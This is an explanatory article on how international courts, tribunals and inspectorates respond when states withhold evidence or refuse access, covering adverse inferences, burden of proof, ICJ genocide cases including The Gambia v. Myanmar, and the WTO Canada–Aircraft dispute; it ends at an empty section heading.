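# Adverse inference from denial of access in international law

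## What a court or inspector can do when a state refuses

When a state refuses to hand over evidence or let inspectors in, the court, tribunal or inspectorate that asked has to decide what the refusal proves. The best-known legal response is the adverse inference, a finding that the withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. International bodies can also respond in other ways, some milder and some much harsher.

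In January 2026, a tribunal hearing Pakistan's complaints about Indian dams on the Indus river system directed India, which takes no part in the case, to produce the logbooks of two hydroelectric plants. The tribunal received the logbooks only in March, from Pakistan, which had obtained them through a parallel proceeding, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

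### Why these bodies depend on the state

A national judge can respond to a refusal by sending police with a warrant. Private arbitrators have no police, but national courts can help them. The English Arbitration Act, for instance, allows a court to enforce an arbitrator's order, as Vera van Houtte (2009) notes in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration*. No one does this for a tribunal that two states have set up between themselves, and its members cannot search a ministry or seize a file. Inspectors are not much better placed, since they need the host government's permission to travel and see only the rooms that its officials open.

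The evidence in such disputes also tends to be where only the state can reach it, such as in a naval archive or a prison register. A state can also make a secrecy claim, which a private company usually cannot, stating that national security prevents it from disclosing evidence or opening a site. Outsiders can rarely test this claim without seeing what it covers. One option is confidential review, in which judges, a neutral expert or inspectors examine the secret material without passing it to the other side, but this also requires the state's cooperation.

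Scharf and Day (2012), in *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences*, ask what the United Nations' main court should do when only one party has access to critical evidence and will not produce it. They find that the Court has been inconsistent. It drew inferences liberally against the withholding state in its first case, *Corfu Channel*, but declined to do so in seemingly similar circumstances in the much later *Crime of Genocide* case.

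### The legal terms, in one invented dispute

Lawyers have several terms for the ways missing proof can decide a case, and an invented dispute helps distinguish them. Upland and Lowland share a river. A treaty limits how much cadmium, a toxic metal, Upland's state-owned smelter may release. One March, the fish in Lowland die. Lowland has water samples from the border and a satellite photo of a plume below the smelter, though an abandoned mine nearby could also have leaked. Upland has the smelter's discharge logs but refuses to hand them over because the plant also makes parts for its navy.

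The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point, and the party that bears it loses if the point stays unproven. Normally each party must prove the facts that its own claim or defence needs, so Lowland has to show that the smelter was the source. If the arbitrators cannot decide between the smelter and the mine, Lowland loses. If the treaty had required Upland to show that its smelter kept within the limit, Upland would lose on the same inconclusive evidence.

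The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a tribunal accepts a fact. If the arbitrators think it 70% likely that the smelter did it, Lowland wins on a balance of probabilities but loses if the standard is "beyond reasonable doubt". The main sets of arbitration rules don't set a standard, van Houtte notes, while human rights courts use the stricter one.

A prima facie case is enough evidence to win on a point if the other side does not answer it. Lowland's samples and photograph might well amount to one. Upland would then have to produce evidence of its own, such as a survey showing that the mine leaked. Arbitrators often describe this as a shift in the burden of proof. Van Houtte, following the American lawyer Jeremy Sharpe, rejects that description because only the duty to produce evidence has moved, and the claimant still has to persuade the arbitrators. The difference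 matters if Upland's survey leaves them undecided, because Lowland then loses. Upland takes a greater risk if it offers no evidence. When Mexico challenged an award in favour of an investor named Feldman, an Ontario court held in 2003 that Mexico had been able to present its case and had failed to rebut a prima facie case of discrimination.

A presumption is a rule that a tribunal must take one fact as true once a party has proved another. Suppose the treaty provided that any cadmium reading above a set level at the border must be treated as caused by the smelter. Lowland would then need to prove only the reading. Upland could use its mine survey to contest the cause only if the presumption were rebuttable, meaning that contrary proof can defeat it.

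If the arbitrators draw an adverse inference, they find that the logs Upland did not produce would have shown a release. Their estimate rises from 70%, perhaps far enough to meet a demanding standard of proof. Van Houtte classes the inference as indirect evidence, weaker than a document, and holds that no party can win on it alone. It also cannot supply details. In her example, a debtor withholds board minutes said to acknowledge a debt, and the tribunal may infer that the debtor admitted owing something, but not how much. Lowland could therefore establish that there was a release and still have no proof of how many kilograms were released, which it needs in order to claim compensation.

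### Six consequences, from mildest to most severe

The order below is rough, and a body may attach more than one of these to the same refusal.

1. The body notes the refusal and goes no further. The treaty that governs the Indus dispute lets the tribunal demand papers, and if a state refuses, the tribunal "shall take formal note of it", a clause that the judges quoted in the Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 19* (2026). The Statute of the International Court of Justice has nearly the same wording, and that court is the best illustration, since it has often been unwilling to go beyond the note. In the invented case the arbitrators would stay at 70%.

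2. The body weighs the refusal as evidence. This is the adverse inference proper, and the clearest examples come from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution and its aftermath. Elsewhere the practice is thin. International judges and arbitrators are widely thought to have the power but seldom use it, according to *La deducción de inferencias negativas de la no producción de prueba* (2017), a Spanish study of several international courts. Published awards may understate the practice, though. Van Houtte cites two treatises whose view is that arbitrators let a party's obstruction colour their judgment and leave it out of their written reasons.

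3. The body uses substitute facts. In trade investigations the term is facts available: other information used in place of what a party failed to supply. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) let a national authority do this when, for example, a foreign exporter will not disclose its costs. The authority need not believe that the real figures were damaging. It only needs a number, and it may take one from published prices or from the complaint that started the case, which is unlikely to flatter the exporter. Lowland's arbitrators could estimate the release from the smelter's known output and the usual cadmium content of its ore. That would give them the quantity that an adverse inference could not.

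4. The burden of proof moves to the state. Human rights courts are the standard example. If someone enters police custody healthy and dies there, the European Court of Human Rights expects the government to explain the death, and holds the state responsible if it cannot. This goes further than weighing a refusal as evidence, because an inference may still leave the judges in doubt, and doubt would ordinarily defeat the claimant. Once the burden has moved, it defeats the state.

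5. The body declares that it cannot verify compliance. A court has to find for one party or the other, and the burden of proof exists so that it can do so even when it does not know what happened. An inspectorate may simply report that it does not know. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can report to its governing board that it is unable to verify this. Such a report accuses nobody. How much it hurts depends on what other governments do with it, and for Iraq, which could not prove that it had disarmed, years of sanctions followed.

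6. The refusal is itself a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to permit a challenge inspection, an inspection at short notice of a site that another party suspects. A member that bars the door violates the convention even if the building behind it is empty. Secrecy is a poor excuse here, because the convention provides for managed access: inspection under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment or restricted rooms, that protect unrelated secrets. Somebody still has to bring the complaint. India has a treaty duty to send Pakistan design data for its dams, but the Court of Arbitration made no finding on whether it had complied, because Pakistan had not put that question before it.

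### Refusal as information, refusal as misconduct

There are two different reasons to attach adverse consequences to a refusal. The first is that a refusal is evidence. A party with helpful documents usually shows them, so a party that hides them probably has unhelpful ones. The strength of this inference depends on how much more often violators refuse than compliant states do. The second reason is deterrence. If states benefit from withholding evidence, they will withhold it, so a tribunal that wants to see documents has to make refusal unattractive whatever the documents contain.

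Legal texts tend to blur the distinction between adverse inferences and penalties. Van Houtte lists the adverse inference among four "sanctions" in the English Arbitration Act, but the other three work differently. They let the arbitrators bar the defaulting party from relying on the material, decide the case on the material they have, or make an order about costs. An order to pay costs penalizes a party without implying anything about what the missing document contained, whereas an inference is a conclusion about the past that the arbitrators are supposed to believe. The Geneva code of civil procedure blurs this distinction further by allowing a judge to treat the opponent's allegation as established when a party refuses to produce a document without legitimate reason.

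The two reasons also call for different safeguards. For the evidential one, the tribunal has to know that the document exists, that the party controls it and roughly what it would contain. In the *Riahi* case before the Iran–United States tribunal, a claimant asked the arbitrators to infer from Iran's failure to produce a company's share register that she owned certain bearer shares. They declined because Iranian law did not require companies to record transfers of bearer shares in the register, so its absence was not evidence of who owned them. This reasoning does not strictly require an order to produce, and van Houtte accepts that a tribunal's general power to weigh evidence covers documents that nobody formally requested.

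Drawing an adverse inference to punish a refusal requires a clear request or order, a chance to explain, and preferably a warning. The evidence rules of the International Bar Association, which many arbitrators follow, make a prior request or order a condition of the inference, and van Houtte advises tribunals to state in advance which inference they have in mind. The inference in a 1996 commercial award had support both as a punishment and as a conclusion from the evidence. One company accused another of misusing its trade secrets, and the accused company refused to hand over the records of its experiments despite a formal request and a warning. The arbitrators knew the records would show when the experiments began. They had "no hesitation" in concluding that the work started before three of the secrets became public.

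In other cases, a tribunal may have good reason to penalise a state for failing to produce documents but little reason to infer a fact from that failure. India's logbooks are an example. India had already filed them with a neutral expert in the parallel proceeding, where Pakistan could read them, so its failure to send them to a second tribunal whose competence it disputes is very weak evidence of what they contain.

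The evidential reason is also not enough by itself to deter refusal. If Upland's logs are damning and the case is worth 100 million dollars, Upland loses the 100 million by producing them. If it refuses, and the arbitrators draw the inference seven times in ten and otherwise find for Upland, its expected loss is 70 million. Refusing is therefore the better choice unless it costs Upland at least another 30 million. Even if the arbitrators drew the inference every time, Upland would be no worse off than if it had produced the logs. To make disclosure the better choice, the tribunal has to add something beyond an accurate guess about the documents, such as costs or a separate finding of breach.

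Any such addition also penalizes states that refuse for innocent reasons, and the harm is greatest when a state claims secrecy. Van Houtte argues that a valid objection rules out the inference altogether, and she counts confidentiality and political sensitivity as valid objections. That is sensible when arbitrators can judge the excuse, as the tribunal did in *INA Corp. v. Iran* when it found Iran's reasons for not producing documents "not convincing". Judges who cannot check a claim of military secrecy are in a worse position. If they accept every such claim, Upland will make one whether or not its smelter does any work for the navy. If they reject them all, they will sometimes rule against a state that complied with the treaty and had a real secret to protect.

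## How the International Court of Justice treats withheld evidence

The International Court of Justice seldom draws an adverse inference against a state that withholds a document. It has been more willing to help a claimant that cannot reach the evidence because the other state controls the place where the events happened. In that situation, the Court lets the claimant rely on indirect evidence without shifting the burden of proof. It did this in its first case, in 1949, and again on 19 November 2026, when it held Myanmar responsible for genocide after Myanmar had shut out United Nations investigators.

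### Article 49

Article 49 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, allows it to ask for documents. Even before the hearings begin, the Court may "call upon the agents to produce any document". Agents are the officials who represent the states in the case. The article ends, "Formal note shall be taken of any refusal" (quoted in Tomka, 2014, *Speech by H.E. Judge Peter Tomka*).

A Hague convention of 1899 on arbitration between states let arbitrators require documents from the parties and take note of any refusal. The 1907 version kept this clause and had governments promise to supply information "as fully as they consider possible", which left each government to decide how much to supply. In 1920, drafters included the clause in the Statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, and its successor, the International Court of Justice, inherited it.

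A harsher clause would also have fitted badly with the rest of the Statute. Under Article 53, if a state does not appear in a case, the judges must still satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law. If a state automatically lost for withholding one file, it would be worse off than a state that never appeared.

Still, Article 49 does not forbid the judges to go further than a formal note. The Statute has few rules on evidence, and Tomka described the Court's freedom in weighing it as "unfettered". A note could therefore lead to an adverse inference or have no further consequence. Devaney (2014), in *The Law and Practice of Fact-Finding before the International Court of Justice*, treats it as unclear whether a state even has a legal duty to comply with a request under the article. He also finds that the Court has never used its fact-finding powers to any meaningful extent,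 which he attributes partly to a lack of resources and mostly to the judges' deference towards sovereign states. The Court waits for the parties to bring it the facts, and has rarely had to deal with an outright refusal.

### Corfu Channel (1949)

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and cut loose 22 mines. Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines or at least known about them, but it had no direct proof of either. Britain also argued that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the Court found the evidence for this insufficient.

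The Court found that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself show that Albania knew of the mines, make it prima facie responsible or shift the burden of proof. But control did affect the methods of proof. A victim state often has no direct evidence because the other state has exclusive control of the territory, so the Court said the victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The Court gave special weight to indirect evidence made up of linked facts that lead logically to a single conclusion, and it required that the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

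Two groups of facts met that test. First, Albania had been watching the channel closely, and in May 1946 one of its coastal batteries had fired in the direction of two British cruisers. When Albania learned of the minefield, it protested against the British sweep, but it did not protest that somebody had mined its waters, warn other ships or open a judicial investigation. Second, naval experts whom the Court sent to the Albanian coast reported that men keeping a normal watch from certain points there must have noticed a minelaying operation in ordinary weather. The Court did not decide who had laid the mines, but by eleven votes to five it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

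In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce evidence. Albania complained that British warships had violated its sovereignty by sailing through the channel, and the answer depended partly on the purpose of the passage. The ships' orders, a set of papers known as XCU, might have shown that purpose, so the Court requested them under Article 49. The British agent pleaded naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The judges acknowledged that they could not know what the orders contained, but held that they could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the actual events indicated. The ships had kept their guns in the normal position, and the Court considered it reasonable to have the crews at action stations because Albania had fired on British ships in May. By fourteen votes to two, the Court found that the October passage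 had not violated Albania's sovereignty, but it unanimously found that the later British minesweeping had.

Lawyers often merge these two episodes when they retell the case. Tomka told the General Assembly's committee that the Court had drawn flexible inferences against the state "which had refused to produce the evidence in question", and Scharf and Day likewise describe inferences against "the non-producing party". In the judgment, the liberal inferences concern Albania and follow from its control of the coast. The Court drew no adverse inference against Britain, which did refuse a direct request from the Court. *Corfu Channel* is therefore good authority for easing proof against a state that controls the scene, but it is authority against drawing an adverse inference from a refusal to produce a document.

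The two rulings can be partly reconciled. The rule about territory helps a claimant left without direct proof, whether or not the other state has behaved badly in court. Albania had less need of that help, since the ships had sailed past its own coast in daylight. But visible conduct is poor evidence of purpose. A commander might have sailed through with guns stowed whether the orders were to provoke the Albanian batteries or to avoid them. The judges decided the question of purpose from the ships' visible conduct, without seeing the document that might have contradicted their conclusion.

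### Bosnia v. Serbia (2007)

In 1993, during the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia, Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the Serbian-dominated Yugoslav state for genocide against Bosnian Muslims. The worst massacre came two years later at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb army forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. That army belonged to a breakaway entity inside Bosnia, so Bosnia had to connect it to the government in Belgrade. It could prove that the Bosnian Serb forces depended so completely on Belgrade that they were in effect its organ. Failing that, it had to prove that Belgrade gave the instructions for the massacre or had effective control of the operation.

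The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council were an obvious source of evidence because the council brought together the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro and directed the Yugoslav army. Belgrade had already given the minutes to the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, also in The Hague, whose judges had agreed to keep parts of them confidential. Bosnia's lawyers had the public version, with passages blacked out, and in December 2005 they asked the International Court to call for the full text. Serbia replied that its government had classified the passages as a military secret and that the criminal tribunal's protective measures covered them. Early in 2006 the Court decided not to request the full text "at this stage", and it never did.

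Bosnia argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof, at least on who was responsible for the acts. The Court replied in its February 2007 judgment that Bosnia already had extensive documentation, especially from the criminal tribunal's accessible records, and had made ample use of it. Bosnia had also called a British general, Sir Richard Dannatt, who drew on those documents to testify about relations between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. The judges added that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions about the missing passages, but they did not say whether they had drawn any.

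This was also not a formal note of the kind Article 49 provides for, because the Court never asked for the papers and so Serbia never refused a request from it. Serbia won on the main question. The judges held that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but that Serbia had neither committed it nor been complicit in it. They found only that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and to cooperate in punishing those responsible.

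Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought it reasonable to expect that the full minutes would have shed light on the two central questions, intent and Serbia's responsibility for the Bosnian Serb forces, and he called the Court's reason for not requesting them worse than its failure to do so. He also thought that the Court, having noted Bosnia's suggestion, should have given it some effect. It could have shifted the burden of proof or, in the language of *Corfu Channel*, allowed a more liberal recourse to inference.

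### Croatia v. Serbia (2015)

Croatia brought a similar case over the fighting on its own territory and tried a version of the first option. It argued that Serbia was better placed to explain what had happened in areas that, according to Croatia, Serbia had exclusively controlled. The judges accepted that the burden of proof is flexible and that a respondent may be better able to establish certain facts. A few years earlier, in the *Diallo* case, they had relaxed the burden for a claimant that had to prove a negative. Here they held that neither the subject matter nor the nature of the dispute justified reversing the burden, since Serbia did not have to prove a negative, such as the absence of killings that would amount to genocide. The Court dismissed Croatia's claim and Serbia's counterclaim because neither side had proved the intent that genocide requires.

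Reversing the burden of proof would have had a strange result in a genocide case. Genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable explanation of the conduct, so Serbia would have had to show that another explanation was reasonable. If the judges were undecided, Serbia would have been found responsible for the gravest international crime. This objection does not apply to Al-Khasawneh's second option, in which the claimant keeps the burden of proof but has more ways of meeting it.

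### The dispute over the Bosnian papers

The inconsistency that Scharf and Day see between *Corfu Channel* and the Bosnian case is less clear than it seems, because Serbia did not have the territorial control that Albania had. Serbia controlled an archive, but Srebrenica is in Bosnia. Whether this difference matters depends on why *Corfu Channel* eased the claimant's proof. If the reason was that the claimant could not get direct evidence, Bosnia should have had the same help, because a closed archive blocks access to evidence as much as closed territory does. If the reason was that a government normally knows what happens on its own territory, Bosnia's claim to the same help is weaker, although a government also knows what is in its own minutes.

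The Court's stated reason, that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, is the hardest part to defend. The amount of evidence does not matter if none of it concerns the link that remains unproven. A thousand documents might prove that Belgrade paid Bosnian Serb officers' salaries without showing whether it had any say in what those officers did at Srebrenica in July 1995.

A better defence of the Court than the one it gave is that an adverse inference could hardly have changed the outcome. Charges of genocide need evidence that is "fully conclusive", and Bosnia's evidence had to tie Belgrade to one operation. The redacted passages might have recorded an order to the Bosnian Serb army, but they might equally have dealt with its fuel supplies, or with something discreditable that had no connection with Bosnia. An adverse inference could not have shown which, and the law required that detail. There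 was also an innocent explanation for the redactions, because the judges of another court had agreed to protect those passages. Finally, the Court depends on states to accept its jurisdiction and obey its judgments, and they could reject a finding of genocide much more easily if it rested on what the judges supposed the redacted passages said.

This is a good argument against inferring that Serbia committed genocide, but it doesn't excuse the Court's failure to request the minutes. A request would have taken very little effort and would have given the judges either the minutes or a proper refusal to weigh. Secrecy was not an insurmountable obstacle either. Judges at the criminal tribunal had the full text, and the Court can close its doors to the public, as Tomka says it did for some witnesses in the Croatian case. However, a closed hearing still shows the evidence to the opposing state,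 which may be the audience a government fears, and the Court has no settled procedure for confidential review.

Devaney concedes that the Court's habit of leaving the facts to the parties has merits, but concludes that it fails when evidence is scarce. He proposes that the judges read their existing powers as allowing them to compel disclosure, which they could do through orders or practice directions without an amendment to the Statute. He also wants them to use provisional measures more often, which are orders the Court can issue while a case is pending.

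### The Gambia v. Myanmar (2026)

In August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked the country's security posts, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, the home of the mostly Muslim Rohingya minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, which had no direct connection with the events, sued Myanmar in 2019 under the Genocide Convention. Myanmar defended the case and called a witness, according to the case history on the *ICJ* page of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). But it did not let a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2017 into the country, or later the IIMM, which collects evidence for future prosecutions.

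The judges therefore had less to rely on than in 2007. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written between the hearings and the judgment, pointed out that no international criminal tribunal had convicted anyone for these events, whereas one had for Srebrenica. The Gambia relied instead on witnesses, satellite images and the work of the two UN bodies, which had investigated from outside the country.

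The Court counted Myanmar's refusal against it, but only in a limited way. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's account, the judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar controlled the relevant information, denied access to investigators or failed to investigate properly. Akin reads this as leaving both the standard and the burden of proof formally unchanged. Another law firm's account, Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), reports the same and adds that the inferences had to concern matters "largely or exclusively within its knowledge". The Court had used the phrase about liberal recourse in 1949, when discussing Albania, and Al-Khasawneh had asked for such recourse in 2007.

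The layout of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) indicates fairly clearly that Myanmar's refusal to admit investigators was not among the reasons for finding genocidal intent. The Court discusses "Myanmar's non-co-operation" in four paragraphs in the part on questions of proof, next to the passages on witness testimony and UN reports. The factors that bear on intent come more than 250 paragraphs later and include discrimination, hate speech, the choice of Rohingya villages as targets, sexual violence, attacks on children and the scale of the operations. None of the headings there mentions the exclusion of investigators.

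The refusal could still have affected the finding of intent indirectly, through the facts that support it. Suppose that survivors from three villages describe soldiers arriving on the same day, separating the men from the women and then burning the houses. The orders and deployment records are in army files that no outsider has seen. If the refusal entitles judges to use inference more liberally, they may conclude that the three attacks followed a common plan. That conclusion is evidence of the "systematic nature" of the operations, one of the factors for intent.

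One passage of the judgment may show something similar. Myanmar had argued that it was fighting insurgents. The judges answered that there was "no evidence before the Court" that its forces had distinguished between civilians and fighters, as quoted in AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling is 'not fair'* (2026). If its soldiers did draw that distinction, Myanmar was the party best able to prove it. Before the judgment, Myanmar had insisted that it did not have to prove any alternative explanation of its conduct, and a critic of its case writing in Just Security agreed that it had no such legal burden. But a state without that burden can still lose if it leaves a prima facie case unanswered.

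It is hard to tell how much the liberal approach affected the result, because the independent evidence was strong. The fact-finding mission had asked only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe something, a lower standard of proof than the Court's, but the judges found its methods rigorous, according to Marko Milanovic in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). They also gave considerable weight to the IIMM's material, which it had collected with the criminal standard in mind. Milanovic notes that the Court still required "fully conclusive" evidence, which he regards as practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even with the liberal approach, The Gambia failed to prove that Myanmar had deliberately imposed conditions of life meant to destroy the group, and it lost its separate claim that Myanmar had publicly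 incited private persons to genocide.

The vote, however, was nine to six, so the finding of genocide would have failed if two judges in the majority had changed sides. Akin reports that the minority objected mainly because the majority had added together a great deal of background material without ruling out other reasonable explanations. Myanmar had offered three: counter-insurgency, forced displacement and collective punishment. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, finds that the judges agreed on the test, which required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence but not the only aim of Myanmar's forces. They disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. With the judges so closely divided, even a modest easing of proof on the underlying facts could have mattered, though the published accounts do not show that it decided any judge's vote.

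Using inferences liberally is in some tension with requiring that the final inference be the only reasonable one. The Court accepted the same combination in 1949, and it can work if judges infer the underlying facts liberally and apply the strict test to the conclusion they draw from them. The risk, as the minority's objection shows, is that each inferred fact may be a little less certain than it looks, so a long chain of them can seem to exclude alternatives that a full record would have left open. Myanmar would be poorly placed to complain, since it could have supplied that record.

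### A breach of its own

In January 2020, the Court ordered provisional measures requiring Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence and preserve what existed. In 2026 it also found that Myanmar had not done so, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports. This failure was a breach in itself, because provisional measures are binding, as the Court established in *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States, 2001). Article 49 provides nothing comparable for a refusal to produce a document.

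An order to preserve evidence is still much weaker than an order to disclose it, because a government can comply by keeping every file intact without showing it to anyone. In 2019 The Gambia asked the Court to order Myanmar to admit the UN's investigators, but the judges thought that measure unnecessary. In May 2024, however, in South Africa's case over Gaza, the Court ordered Israel to give unimpeded access to investigators with a mandate from the competent UN bodies. If Israel keeps such investigators out, South Africa can allege a breach of the order and also ask for the liberal use of inferences that the Court allowed against Myanmar. A ruling on either point is some way off, since Israel's last written pleading is not due until May 2029.

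## How WTO panels treat withheld information

The Statute of the International Court of Justice leaves it unclear whether a state must hand over a document that the judges request. WTO rules are firmer, and since 1999 WTO judges have treated answering requests for information as a legal duty. Yet panels seldom infer that a withheld document would have hurt the case of the government that withheld it. When a government that withholds evidence loses, it is more often because it left a prima facie case unanswered.

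### The duty to answer a panel

A trade dispute goes first to a panel, usually of three specialists, who establish the facts and apply the treaties. Points of law can then be appealed to the Appellate Body, designed as a standing bench of seven. Article 13 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty that governs both stages, gives each panel "the right to seek information" from any person or body it chooses and provides that a member "should respond promptly and fully" when a panel asks. The panel may not reveal confidential information without permission from whoever supplied it.

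It was unclear whether the rule that members "should" answer a panel's requests for information was binding until *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), a dispute between Brazil and Canada over aircraft subsidies. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that members have a legal duty to answer. It reasoned that if members could ignore these requests, the panel's right to make them would be meaningless, and any government could stop a panel from finding the facts.

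Canada had won the part of the appeal about its refusal, but it objected to the reasoning. The Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement* (1999), a statement to the other members, accused the judges of reading "should" as "shall" and "seek" as "require". It noted that the other three sentences of the same paragraph use "shall". Canada also predicted that complainants would file unsupported allegations and leave the panel to investigate for them, which would make the number of cases rise exponentially.

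An appendix to the treaty gives Canada's reading some support. A panel may appoint a group of experts to advise it, and members "shall respond promptly and fully" to that group's requests, according to the text in the WTO's index of its case law, so the drafters evidently knew how to write an obligation. But it would be strange if a government had to answer a panel's technical advisers and could ignore the panel itself, so the Appellate Body's reading seems better. The flood of cases never came either, and members filed fewer complaints over the following decade.

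### Canada – Aircraft: a loan on unknown terms

In the 1990s Embraer of Brazil and Bombardier of Canada competed for much of the world market in regional jets. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports. A loan from a state bank is a subsidy only if it confers a benefit, meaning terms better than the borrower could have found on the market. Canada's state-owned Export Development Corporation (EDC) lent money to airlines that bought Bombardier jets. Canada did not deny this, but Brazil still had to show that the loans were on better terms than the market offered.

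Brazil could document only one deal. In April 1997 the American company ASA Holdings and its airline bought 30 Bombardier jets with EDC financing. ASA's published reports showed that the interest was based on US Treasury rates or LIBOR, a benchmark for lending between banks, but they did not give the margin added to that rate. Without the margin, nobody could tell whether the loan's terms were better than the market's.

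Brazil's other evidence was EDC's accounts and remarks by its officials. A former EDC president had said that its financing gave Canadian exporters "an edge". He had also told parliament that EDC aimed to earn about the rate of inflation on its capital, whereas a private lender would need 15% or 20%. Canada attributed the "edge" to EDC's knowledge of export markets and noted that EDC's interest margin, 3.03% in 1996, compared well with that of commercial banks. It also gave the panel an internal resolution that required EDC to charge its own costs plus a minimum margin for risk, but allowed exceptions.

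In October 1998 Brazil asked the panel to obtain complete details of everything EDC and several other Canadian programmes had done for the aircraft industry. The panel refused, explaining in its report, published in April 1999, that such a general request was suitable for a commission of inquiry but not for a panel. It waited for both sides' written arguments and then asked only about transactions mentioned in them. On 13 December it requested the terms of the ASA loan and a copy of the contract.

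Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had made no allegation about ASA and that the information was commercially confidential. The panel answered the first point by noting that Brazil had challenged all EDC lending for regional aircraft, and that this was an example of it.

### The safe in the Brazilian mission

The panel had already adopted special procedures for confidential information at Canada's own request. Only people who had signed a non-disclosure declaration and did not work for an aircraft maker could see the papers. They could take notes but not make copies, and the panel could not publish the information in its report.

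Canada objected to letting Brazil keep Canada's confidential papers at Brazil's Geneva mission. The first draft of the rules would have required Brazil's lawyers to read the papers at the WTO or at a Canadian mission. Brazil wanted a set in its own mission because the case was on an accelerated timetable and its lawyers expected to work at night and at weekends. The panel agreed, provided that Brazil kept the papers in a safe in a locked room that Canada could inspect. Canada then announced that it would submit nothing confidential under these rules, because it feared that the papers would be photocopied. It argued that an airline could force a manufacturer's price down far more effectively by showing it a copy of a rival's offer than by describing the offer from notes.

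The panel replied that the information needed protecting in any form, and that a dishonest official could profit from notes too. The panel was right that both versions depended on good faith, but Canada's worry had some basis because the papers would have been kept in the mission of the country where its competitor was based. Letting only the panel read the contract would have removed that risk. The Understanding makes this difficult because it bars private communications between one party and a panel, a rule the European Communities cited when they opposed special procedures during the appeal.

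### Why the panel drew no inference

Brazil asked the panel to presume that the contract would have hurt Canada's case. The panel accepted that it might have to draw such an inference where there was "sufficient basis" for it, especially if only one party held the evidence. It found no such basis because Brazil had "made no attempt to demonstrate" that ASA borrowed at below-market rates. It therefore rejected the claim against EDC's lending.

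Brazil complained that this gave governments a "simple and foolproof roadmap" for avoiding liability. The panel's position is somewhat circular, since the missing proof was the interest rate, which Canada had withheld. Brazil could still have done more with what it had, for example by comparing ASA's repayment period with those that private lenders offered. It raised the repayment period only on appeal, arguing that 16.5 years was well beyond the 10 years that an international arrangement on export credits allowed. Canada then cited four other aircraft financings that ran for 15.25 to 18.25 years.

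The refusal was also weaker evidence than it looks, because Canada withheld papers on several other programmes in the same case, some as commercial secrets and some under cabinet privilege, which protects ministers' deliberations. A refusal reveals little about a particular document if the government refuses most requests.

Canada did lose on another programme because of its secrecy. Technology Partnerships Canada had given Bombardier 87 million dollars, and Brazil needed to show that the money depended on expected exports. Brazil had plenty of public evidence, including the programme's stated aims, application forms and funding record. Canada responded with documents so heavily redacted that the panel found them of no value, and it refused to release the papers that explained why officials had approved the grants. The panel held that Canada had not rebutted the prima facie case and said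 it did not need to consider Brazil's request for adverse inferences. Canada's conduct was much the same on both programmes, but the outcomes differed because Brazil could prove more about this one without Canada's help.

### What the Appellate Body would have done

Canada argued on appeal that a panel may not ask for information until the complainant has made out a prima facie case. The Appellate Body rejected this argument as having no basis in the treaty. A panel may need the information to decide whether there is a prima facie case, and a government that refuses because the case against it is weak is deciding that question itself. The judges were also unsympathetic to Canada's confidentiality argument. Canada had asked them to apply during the appeal the same procedures that it had told the panel were inadequate, a request they found "curious".

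They then held that panels may draw adverse inferences whether or not the other evidence amounts to a prima facie case. The WTO agreement on subsidies expressly states that panels should draw them when a party does not cooperate in a dispute over subsidies that are unlawful only if they harm another member's trade. The judges saw no reason why a panel should have less power over export subsidies, which the agreement bans outright. They added that an adverse inference is a conclusion the facts have to support, not a penalty.

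The facts supported an adverse inference fairly well. Nothing suggested that the contract did not exist or was irrelevant, Canada never denied having it, and its excuses had failed. The appeal judges said they "might well have concluded" that the withheld information included something damaging to Canada. But they upheld the panel because their task was to correct errors of law, and the panel had not made one or abused its discretion by finding that Brazil had not done enough. Another panel could have reached the opposite decision on the same record and also been upheld.

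The Appellate Body instructed panels to warn parties during the proceedings that refusing to provide information may lead to an inference. It also noted that Brazil could bring a new complaint, which Brazil did in 2001. Brazil began by asking the new panel to obtain the terms of EDC's financing, a request it said was "necessitated by Canada's refusal" to produce evidence. Canada replied that the request was premature and pointed to how the first panel had handled the matter, according to the letters in the WTO's record of the case. In January 2002 the second panel found that some of the Canadian loans were prohibited export subsidies, including a loan for Air Wisconsin that Canada had openly offered in order to match Brazilian financing.

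### Wheat gluten and rice

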